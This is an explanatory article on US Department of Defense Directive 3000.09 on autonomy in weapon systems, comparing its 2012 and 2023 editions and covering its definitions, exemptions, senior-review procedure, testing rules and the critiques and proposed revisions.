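# DoD Directive 3000.09: United States policy on autonomy in weapon systems, 2012 and 2023

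## What the directive is and the terms it uses

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States Department of Defense's internal policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It also sets testing requirements and requires senior officials' approval for some autonomous weapons.

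The directive does not ban any class of weapon. Press accounts have reported otherwise so often that the Congressional Research Service corrects them in its *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers. The directive also does not require a "human in the loop". That phrase never appears in department policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS.

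### An order inside one department

A DoD directive is an instruction from the department's leadership to everyone below it. Lauren Kahn, a researcher who later advised the Pentagon on the subject, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that this one "establishes policy, delegates authority, and assigns responsibilities". Much of it lists who does what, including which under secretary oversees testing standards, who looks after training and who signs off. The current edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, the defense agencies and every other body within the department.

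The directive applies only to the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone strikes. It also does not cover police forces or weapons manufacturers, and its rules affect manufacturers only through the department as their customer.

The directive is also not a statute. Congress never voted on it, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. A president can also order a rewrite. In June 2026, Donald Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has so far imposed a reporting duty. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons,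 according to the Congressional Research Service.

### How the 2012 text came about

Paul Scharre worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013, according to his author page at Just Security, an online law and policy journal, and led the working group that drafted the directive. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed it on 21 November 2012. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch had published "Losing Humanity", a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The directive is very unlikely to have been a reply, because two days is too short a time to draft and clear fifteen pages of policy. Even so, a post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva (2012) compared the two documents before the end of the month.

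The directive was the first published national policy devoted to autonomy in weapons. A 2011 British military doctrine note on unmanned aircraft had already defined "autonomous", but its definition was very different from the American one.

According to its purpose clause, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or objects that nobody intended to target. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes this aim as minimizing "the chances of armed robots running amok".

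According to Scharre's book, American forces already relied on a good deal of autonomy in homing munitions, shipboard missile defenses and equipment that jams enemy radar. The directive gives those established uses what Scharre calls a "green light", so developers can keep building such systems under the ordinary acquisition rules. A novel use gets a "yellow light", which means senior officials review it before the department spends large sums on development and again before the weapon is fielded. The drafters wanted to make sure that nobody developed and deployed an autonomous weapon without enough oversight. Scharre writes that "the policy is silent" on whether the department would ever approve one.

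In an interview with C4ISRNET (2019), he said the directive lays out a process for reviewing weapons but leaves open the larger question of what the department's policy on autonomy and human control is, including whether a soldier should make the final decision to attack or oversee a machine that makes it.

The 2012 directive doesn't require a human to be "in the loop" for lethal decisions, although Human Rights Watch (2013) described this as a basic requirement. Human Rights Watch also called the directive "in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons", subject to waivers. That description is closer to the text, since most lethal autonomous weapons did need special permission. But a moratorium normally means that permission is unavailable, and under the directive any weapon that met the criteria could in principle get it.

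### The editions from 2012 to 2023

The 2012 directive was set to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the department reissued, cancelled or recertified it within five years. Human Rights Watch counted the expiry date among the directive's weaknesses.

On 8 May 2017 the Department of Defense published an amended edition of *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), marked "Incorporating Change 1", which kept the old title and date. A note in it describes the changes as administrative updates to organizational titles and references. Nearly all of them were, but the amendment also removed the expiry clause. Otherwise the directive would have lapsed in November 2022, two months before its replacement was ready.

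Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, approved that replacement on 25 January 2023. Garamone (2023), in the department's news story *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, gave three reasons for it: technology had advanced, the department's structure had changed since 2012, and the security environment had shifted. The Department of Defense's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, also cited the department's rules, which require it to reissue directives within certain periods.

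The directive needed updating partly because the department had reorganized. The 2012 text required the signature of the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, but Scharre (2023) explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department split that office in two in 2018. For almost five years, the directive named an approving official whose post no longer existed. Technology had also changed, since the deep learning boom began in 2012, the year of the first edition. The 2023 edition ties any use of artificial intelligence in these weapons to ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020.

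Officials played down the revision. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of it, told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that it was "not a major policy change". Scharre's line-by-line notes support this on the core of the policy. The sentence about appropriate levels of human judgment did not change, and the essentials of the review process stayed largely the same. But Scharre also identifies substantive changes, including a wider set of defensive weapons that can skip senior review, so "clarification", the word another official used to Garamone, slightly understates the revision.

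Some of the terms also changed in 2023. "Human-supervised" weapons became "operator-supervised", and the definitions now refer to "an operator" instead of "a human operator". Both glossaries define an operator as a person, so the loss of the word "human" is less alarming than it looks.

### The three classes of weapon

The directive sorts weapons into classes, and the class largely decides how much scrutiny a weapon gets.

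The 2023 text defines an **autonomous weapon system** as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". The usual example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s. It searches for enemy radar signals, and when it detects one, it homes in on the source and destroys it. The people who launch it don't need to know which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one.

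A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups such as one particular formation of tanks, that an operator has selected. A familiar example is a fire-and-forget homing missile, which steers itself to a target that a person has picked. Under the glossary's definition, such a weapon can also detect, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, provided the operator still decides what to engage.

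Some homing missiles are harder to classify because they lock on only after launch, so no one has confirmed that the object the seeker finds is the one the operator chose. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the seeker's view when it switches on are the ones the operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how the crew uses the missile.

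An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** picks its own targets and fires on them without waiting for approval, but lets an operator step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships, works this way when its crew sets it to engage incoming missiles automatically, though it also has modes with less autonomy.

In the glossaries of both editions, the definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes supervised weapons. Popular summaries tend to obscure this. The Congressional Research Service, for instance, matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human "in the loop", supervised weapons to a human "on the loop" and autonomous weapons to a human "out of the loop", as if the three categories were separate. As a writer at Duck of Minerva noted in 2012, if supervised weapons are only one kind of autonomous weapon, the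 directive also covers autonomous weapons that nobody can call off.

### Who selects the target

None of these definitions refers to how intelligent the weapon is. The US Navy used the Bat, a radar-guided bomb, against Japanese shipping in 1945. In an interview for *Army of None*, Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, described it to Scharre as an early lethal autonomous weapon, because its radar handled the final attack without help. Under the directive's definitions, however, it is semi-autonomous, because the crew of a patrol aircraft had already identified the target, a destroyer, as hostile before they launched the bomb.

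The British Brimstone missile is harder to classify. In one mode, the crew marks out a "kill box" and fires several missiles into it, and the missiles coordinate to divide the vehicles or boats there among them. In a May 2013 test, they destroyed three boats and left neutral vessels nearby undamaged. Scharre still classes Brimstone as semi-autonomous because it cannot loiter, though he admits that the line between it and an autonomous weapon is thin. The crew has to know that there are targets in the box before firing, or the missiles will be wasted. A drone with the same seeker and algorithms that could patrol the box and wait would be an autonomous weapon, because the crew could launch it with no particular target in mind.

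Britain defined "autonomous" more narrowly. Its 2011 doctrine note reserved the word for systems with a human level of situational understanding and called everything short of that "automated". The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles, is automated under this definition, whereas the directive would class it as a supervised autonomous weapon. The British definition allowed the government to tell a United Nations meeting in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist and perhaps never would, although the Harpy had been in service for decades.

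An advantage of the American approach is that it covers simple machines as well as sophisticated ones. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Horowitz and Kahn note that the Pentagon fielded the Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns in the 1980s, long before modern artificial intelligence. They also argue that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that it is more useful to ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous.

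The directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon fits both definitions if it can select targets but its users intend never to let it do so. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, so users reportedly run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The article concludes that a weapon's class depends on the choice to let it act as well as on its technical capacity. This reading fits the word "intended" but strains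 the word "can". The 2023 directive partly addresses the problem by requiring senior approval for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, except in exempt uses.

### What lies outside the directive

The 2023 text does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (by laser or wire, for example), mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The 2012 list of exclusions was much the same, but it lacked the last item and covered unarmed platforms only if they were unmanned.

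Some of these would not meet the definitions even without the exclusion. An unguided bomb doesn't select targets, and an operator steers a wire-guided missile. A mine, however, would arguably count as an autonomous weapon if it were not excluded, because no operator decides who sets it off once it is in the ground. Malicious software that chose which computers to attack would raise the same question, and the directive excludes it too. The directive does cover electronic attack, such as jamming, because its rules extend to force that is neither lethal nor kinetic.

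The last exclusion on the list, for systems that are not weapons, has become more important because militaries now use software to find and recommend targets. US Central Command has used one such system, Maven, in the war with Iran. Horowitz and Kahn are clear that these tools are not weapon systems, because people decide whether to accept a recommendation and then pass the target to whoever operates the weapon. Just Security is less sure that this distinction will last. If autonomy is spread across a network of connected platforms, with AI agents planning an attack and carrying out its steps, it may be hard to say which part of the network is the weapon system.

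## Deciding whether a weapon needs senior approval

A program office developing a weapon with autonomous functions has to find out early whether three senior officials must approve it. This was hard under the 2012 text, which listed the uses exempt from senior review but named no office that could settle a doubtful case. Scharre told Breaking Defense that "it wasn't necessarily clear what to do" or whom to ask. In 2023 the Department of Defense added a flow chart that reduces the decision to four questions.

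### The four questions

The chart applies to any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that someone proposes for formal development or for fielding, including a modified version of an existing weapon. Its questions are, in substance:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, because it doesn't differ substantially from what the officials approved? Or is it intended to work only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
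2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that targets materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) and defends crewed platforms or installations against attacks that leave little time to react or arrive in overwhelming numbers?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that targets materiel and defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel?

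If the answer to any of the four questions is yes, the weapon follows the ordinary acquisition process, so the order of the questions does not affect the result. If all four answers are no, the weapon needs senior review. If the officials then refuse approval, the chart ends at a box that reads "Do not develop or field the system."

An exempt weapon does not need senior review, but it must still meet the directive's requirements on human judgment, testing and legal review. The 2023 text also calls for acquisition guidance that requires programs to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, compares this to adding a box that programs must check. Under the 2012 text, the acquisition process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed review.

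### The exemptions of 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense had three exemptions in the 2012 text and has four in the 2023 text.

| Use | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons, against any target | Exempt, but on an uncrewed platform the weapon must not pick new targets if communications fail | Exempt if the weapon has no intended autonomous mode; no rule on lost communications |
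| Supervised defense of crewed installations and platforms, against materiel | Exempt for static defense of installations and for weapons aboard the platform | Exempt, including weapons located elsewhere and connected by a network |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, against materiel | Senior review | Exempt |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Exempt | Exempt |

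Neither edition lets a supervised weapon target people without senior review. The 2012 exemption from review excluded "selecting humans as targets", and the 2023 exemption covers only "materiel targets", which Scharre reads as the same rule in simpler words. Mark Gubrud writes for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which supports a ban on autonomous weapons. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, summed up the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." This summary is slightly too simple, because Scharre counts aircraft and vehicles as materiel, and many of those carry people. A supervised weapon that shoots down a piloted bomber is therefore attacking materiel, even if the pilot dies.

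Scharre points out a drawback of adding networked defense. When a weapon sits on the base or ship it protects, people nearby can shut it down by hand if it malfunctions, but an operator connected to it only by a network can't.

A weapon with one intended autonomous mode cannot use the semi-autonomous exemption, but it may still qualify for one of the other three exemptions. Scharre's claim that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go to review is therefore slightly too broad.

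### When communications fail

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons carried on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if the link to the operator weakened or failed, they would not select and attack anything an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 version contains no such rule.

Most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes them as "scrap" once jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link. An obvious remedy is to let the drone carry on alone. T. K. Adams, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, argued in 2001 that full autonomy would be needed as a fallback for this reason, according to ICRAC's *US killer robot policy*, a later essay by Gubrud. The 2012 text did not exempt that fallback from senior approval, but it did let a weapon finish attacking a target that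 an operator had already chosen. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could do this, according to Just Security.

Dropping the rule probably changes less than it seems to. If designers intend a drone to search for its own targets once an enemy jams it, the drone has an autonomous mode, so the 2023 text still requires senior review. Weapons must also still break off an engagement, or seek further input from the operator, if they can't complete it as intended. But the condition about modes depends on what the designers intend, so it doesn't cover what a weapon might do by accident, as the old rule did. The old rule was also easy to test by cutting the link and watching what the weapon did. Scharre, who set out to comment only on the most significant changes, doesn't mention the deletion.

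### Four weapons and their results

The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The classifications below are therefore inferences from the directive's text, not official rulings, except where a named source supports them.

In the simplest case, a pilot picks out an enemy tank and fires a homing missile at it. The missile is semi-autonomous, and both editions exempt it from senior approval. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also classifies guided missiles as semi-autonomous when a person has identified the target.

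Patriot air-defense batteries and Aegis warships are harder to classify. Scharre names both as systems with several modes and varying levels of autonomy, so neither is purely semi-autonomous. Their automatic modes are presumably still exempt when they protect a staffed base or a crewed ship from incoming missiles, provided an operator can stop the engagement. The exemption depends on how the system is used. If the Army wanted a Patriot battery to automatically shoot down any aircraft that crossed a front line, whether or not a base was under attack, the answer to all four questions would be no, and the proposal would need senior review.

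Under the 2012 directive, a supervised gun defending an uncrewed vessel needed senior review because the exemption covered only "manned" platforms. The 2023 text exempts it. Scharre confirms that the department can now put a supervised weapon on an uncrewed vehicle "without any special approval". This is hard to reconcile with Horowitz's assurance that the revision was not a major change.

The new exemption is also looser than the one for crewed ships because, as Scharre noticed, it isn't limited to local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, it would let the gun fire on a single slow boat, since a boat counts as materiel even with sailors aboard. An operator must still be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, but on an uncrewed vessel the operator needs a communications link to do so. The deleted 2012 rule would not have covered this case,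 because it applied only to semi-autonomous weapons.

A loitering munition is a drone that stays over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose a crew launches one with instructions to destroy any tank of a particular model. The munition is lethal and isn't defending anything, so only the semi-autonomous exemption could spare it senior review. The 2023 text appears to exclude it from that exemption because of one phrase in the glossary.

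### What counts as a "specific target group"

A semi-autonomous weapon may engage individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The 2012 text did not define that phrase, so a developer could have argued that all the tanks of one model in an area were a group, and that the operator had selected the group by loading the model's description into the munition.

In the mid-2000s, Lockheed Martin was developing small missiles for the Air Force and the Army that would fly to an area and wander in search of generic targets such as tanks, rocket launchers, radars or people. Both programs were cancelled amid legal, ethical and technical questions. Gubrud asked in *US killer robot policy* whether the 2012 directive would class such weapons as autonomous or semi-autonomous, which its text did not make clear.

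Under the 2023 definition, a specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A type of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft", does not count. A munition that searches for one model of tank is therefore autonomous. The same munition would be semi-autonomous if scouts had found a formation of those tanks and the operator had sent it against that formation, because a person would have picked out the actual tanks beforehand.

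Scharre calls this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is. He writes that the undefined phrase had been "a source of considerable confusion". The confusion mattered because the semi-autonomous exemption is the broadest of the four, covering lethal force, offensive missions and human targets. If "every enemy vehicle in this province" could count as a group, an operator could leave nearly all the choosing to the machine and the weapon would still be exempt.

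The definition does not settle some hard cases. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security in July 2026, imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of war.

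The directive sets no limit on how old the operator's information may be or how far a target group may spread out. But its rule for missiles that lock on after launch suggests one, because crews must do what they can to keep other targets out of the seeker's view. Once tanks have dispersed among other vehicles, a swarm that can recognize only their model is in effect searching for a type of target rather than the group the operator selected. On that reading, the weapon has become autonomous in mid-flight, which fits poorly with a policy that classifies weapons before they are fielded.

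Another glossary change makes the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons slightly less clear. The 2012 directive defined "target selection" as the "determination" that a target was to be engaged, while the 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator must select the targets, but the weapon may identify *potential* targets by itself. The directive now describes these two tasks in almost the same terms, distinguished by the words "for engagement".

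### Approved weapons that change

A weapon that has senior approval may need it again after a later change. Suppose the officials have approved an autonomous drone for attacks on radar sites, and the military service that operates it now wants it to attack trucks as well. The 2023 text requires a new review if a change to the algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected adversary countermeasures is so substantial that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval. Trucks are a very different target set from radar sites, so the drone would presumably need new approval before formal development and again before fielding.

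A smaller change might not need new senior approval. If the drone was already approved to attack several kinds of radar, adding a similar model could fall within the scope of that approval. Whether it does depends largely on how broadly officials worded the original approval, which gives a military service a reason to ask for broad wording.

Scharre calls the rule "a particularly consequential addition". The 2012 text required new tests after changes, and it barred commanders from modifying weapons to operate outside the exempt uses without approval. But it didn't say when a modified version of an approved weapon had to go back to the senior officials. The 2023 text also covers conversions, so if engineers add software that lets an ordinary remote-controlled gun choose its own targets, the converted gun needs senior review unless its use is exempt.

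Under the directive, testers must confirm that crews or engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms with new data, but a substantial change to those algorithms can trigger a new review. Retraining a drone to recognize a vehicle it has never attacked could change both its algorithms and its target set. The directive doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a substantial change.

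### Disputes over where the line falls

Gubrud mainly objected that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is "fuzzy and broken". A semi-autonomous weapon may do almost everything except select its targets, and the 2012 text didn't specify what selecting involves. Gubrud asked whether a spoken OK or a gesture would count as selecting. Such a weapon would need at most a trivial modification, perhaps a hack, to work without the operator. Gubrud counted at least three companies already selling such systems.

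Gubrud made a similar point about homing missiles. The directive calls them semi-autonomous, but he argued that they are fully autonomous after launch. Since the directive doesn't restrict seeker technology, better sensors could turn a homing missile into a weapon that searches for targets.

The 2023 directive addresses part of Gubrud's objection. A missile sent to hunt for a type of target is now clearly autonomous, however good its seeker. A weapon with an intended autonomous mode can't be classed as semi-autonomous, and commanders may not modify a weapon to work outside the exemptions without approval. Operators must also have an interface that lets them make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets, which suggests that a reflexive tap on a screen isn't enough. But the directive still doesn't specify what an operator must know or do to select a target. That part of the objection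 stands, and it applies to the class of weapon that gets the least senior scrutiny.

Bondar and Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy* that the directive's definition describes a function, selecting and engaging targets, but that people apply it only to the drone or missile that carries out the strike. In their view, software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides what to strike and when can perform the same function. They want the definition to cover "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

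The paper's evidence comes mostly from Ukraine, which fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. A strike by one small drone can require three to six people to carry out, and according to the paper, only software can reduce that number. The paper predicts that such software will eventually run the whole process from detection to attack, so its argument is largely about the future.

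One reply is that the current directive may already cover this. Horowitz and Kahn's argument for excluding targeting software assumes that a person accepts each recommendation and passes it on. If nobody does, the software and the drones it commands could together count as one autonomous weapon system, and the 2023 text already takes account of weapons linked by a network. Horowitz has also said that the current version can adapt to new technologies, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

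The CSIS proposal is also inconsistent about which agents it covers. Its definition is limited to agents that select and engage targets, but the paper then says it would cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include a program that merely sorts intelligence reports. The rule on modified weapons would also be hard to apply. Bondar and Mande want software that can connect to any approved drone, but if the whole network counted as one weapon, each new kind of drone might change the network's missions or targets enough to require another senior review.

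Tan proposes a narrower update that would keep the existing classes. The department would explain how they apply to current weapons, how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, and where AI agents that plan and carry out attacks belong. This would not satisfy critics such as Gubrud, who object that the semi-autonomous class itself is too broad. But it would deal with the problem of the scattered tanks, which crews can expect to face often because vehicles under attack tend to disperse.

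## Getting a weapon approved: tests, signatures and waivers

A weapon that fits none of the exemptions needs approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 text, the body responsible for the weapon submits the request, whether that is a military department, Special Operations Command, or a defense agency or field activity. The request goes to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, marked for the Director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, a post Horowitz held in 2023. The 2012 text named three officials to receive submissions but didn't specify which one would start the review.

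### The working group and the signatures

In 2023 the Department of Defense created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the review. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair. Its members represent the under secretaries who sign approvals, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the operational testing office and four offices that serve the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A military service can ask the group whether its weapon needs senior approval and what problems might come up in a review.

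Senior reviewers, not the working group, make the decision. Breaking Defense reported that the senior review would "come in the form of" the working group, but in the same article Horowitz said that senior reviewers are still "ultimately making the call". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the new procedure makes approval easier because project managers now know which criteria they must meet.

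Three officials must all approve a weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the research under secretary's place, and the other two must approve again. Under the 2012 directive, one set of three officials approved weapons at both stages, and it included the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs rather than the Vice Chairman.

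The 2012 text didn't define formal development or fielding. Under the 2023 text, formal development of a major program begins at Milestone B, when the department commits to full engineering work. For smaller programs, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology-maturation phase. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the department acquired it, and doesn't include tests, exercises or experiments.

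A military service can therefore build and fly prototypes for years before the senior officials review them. Horowitz stressed that the directive does not cover science and technology work, and Breaking Defense noted in 2023 that even the most advanced programs, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still at that stage. But sending a prototype into combat would count as fielding.

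The 2023 text requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. A finished weapon bought from a company therefore seems to need only the second review. If so, the reviewers would first see it after the design was complete.

### What the officials verify

The 2012 text listed five checks before formal development and six before fielding. The 2023 text lists seven at each stage. The review before development mostly covers designs and plans, and the one before fielding covers what the program has built and tested.

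| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding | New in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Equipment, doctrine and training demonstrably allow it | Reviewers consider the planned use of the weapon |
| Limits on engagements | Time, area and other limits match what commanders and operators intend | No separate check | Area and other limits |
| Risks to non-targets | Design and planned use account for them | No separate check | The whole check |
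| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures | Protections and monitoring are in place | Monitoring |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance and show that reprogramming is fast enough | Reprogramming |
| Training | No separate check | Operators and commanders have adequate training and use it | None |
| Operator interface | No separate check | Trained operators can readily understand it | None |
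| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the AI will follow them | Both checks |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review | None |

The 2012 text already required a weapon to finish its engagements within the time its commander and operator intended. The 2023 text added geographic area, and Scharre concludes that the department therefore can't field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". This is true, but the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander who let a drone hunt across a whole sea for a week would still have set bounds.

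Scharre calls the check on non-targets an important addition, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. Reviewers have to consider the weapon's targeting logic together with the plan for using it. A drone that homes in on radar might pass this check for use over open ocean but fail it for use near a civilian airport, which has its own radars. The directive doesn't specify how much risk to non-targets is acceptable.

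An AI system that passed its tests can fail when its surroundings change, a problem Scharre calls brittleness. To address this, a program must have a way to detect changes in the environment, the data or the way crews use the weapon that could cause failures. It must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

### The AI principles in 2026

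Any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that uses AI must follow the five DoD AI Ethical Principles, even if it is exempt from senior review. "Responsible" means people exercise appropriate judgment and stay answerable for the AI. "Equitable" means they take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. "Traceable" means the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit it. "Reliable" means the AI has well-defined uses and is tested within those uses throughout its life. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior, which may be hard to provide in a weapon designed to work out of radio contact.

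The directive also requires consistency with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a June 2022 plan for putting the principles into practice.

It is less clear now than in 2023 whether all this still stands. On 9 January 2026 the department issued an AI strategy memo with a section on "clarifying 'Responsible AI'". According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the memo calls for AI models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and for updated guidance to match. The firm's summary doesn't mention a repeal of the principles or the pathway. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the memo implies that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

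The principles are probably still in force. The directive reprints them in full, so they bind weapon programs until someone rewrites it. The Congressional Research Service still listed them as a requirement in March 2026. The pathway is less secure because the directive only refers to it by name, so the department could revise or drop it without changing the directive.

In June, Trump ordered an update that could change this, but it was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for a yearly review of the directive. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which overlaps with "reliable" and "governable". Its closest match to "equitable" is a ban on using AI to "embed ideological bias", which is a different concern from, say, a sensor that misidentifies some groups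 of people more often than others.

### Testing, including for exempt weapons

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through testing, even if it needs no senior approval. The 2023 text adds that this applies however the department acquires the weapon, and whether or not the Pentagon's central testing officials oversee it. A homing missile and a drone that picks its own targets therefore fall under the same section, though the amount of testing should vary with the harm a failure could do.

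Engineers have to verify and validate the hardware and software, which means checking that they meet their specifications and do their intended job. The military must also test the weapon during development and then under realistic operating conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Testers have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed and which appears only when the parts of a system interact with each other or with a complicated environment. The 2023 text also requires repeated cyber testing and checks to ensure that any AI is robust.

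In both editions, the rules on retesting refer to a system's operating states, such as searching, tracking or attacking, and to its "state transition matrix", which describes how it can move from one state to another. Suppose a software patch lets a drone go straight from searching to attacking, without tracking the target. Testers have already seen every state, but the matrix has changed, so the drone may behave in ways the original tests didn't cover.

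Under the 2012 text, testers had to run a regression test after any software change, to check that existing functions still worked. They also had to test every new or revised operating state. The 2023 text calls for the "best-available" methods instead of a regression test, and Scharre welcomes the flexibility because the technology moves fast. Testing of new operating states now depends on directions from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In 2012 the Director could decide only whether to retest the whole system.

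The Congressional Research Service writes that any change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require the system to be tested again. That describes the 2012 rule better than the 2023 one. Retesting now relies more on one office, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

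Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warned that a hurried rewrite of the directive could compress testing further. He was concerned about friendly fire and civilian deaths, but he also argued that the United States could lose bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident with an autonomous weapon, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. The June memorandum lends some support to this worry because it calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for rigorous testing, but has no guidance for when the two conflict.

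### "Sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels"

In the 2012 text, testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons work as expected and are robust, while in the 2023 text they "provide sufficient confidence" of this. Scharre calls the new wording a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch objects that the phrase is weaker and counts six uses of it in the 2023 text and none in the 2012 text.

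The new wording is more accurate about what testing can do, since no number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to confuse it. But the directive sets no standard for what counts as "sufficient". It does put the research under secretary in charge of overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre thinks will help to settle how safe a weapon has to be. Without those thresholds, the officials who want a weapon could also decide how much confidence is enough. The softening is only partial, because the section on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

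Human Rights Watch also noticed that "shall" had become "will" throughout. A Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing on 30 January 2023 that this wasn't "an intentional change" and followed the department's style guide. The guide does tell writers not to use "shall", so this objection is weak.

Under a new passage in the definition of "failure", minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Some such statement is reasonable, because a weapon that never fires is safe but useless. Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be the right answer for weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. That is an argument for a ban, which the directive was never going to contain. A narrower complaint is that the definition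 doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, or whether an important mission justifies accepting more mistakes.

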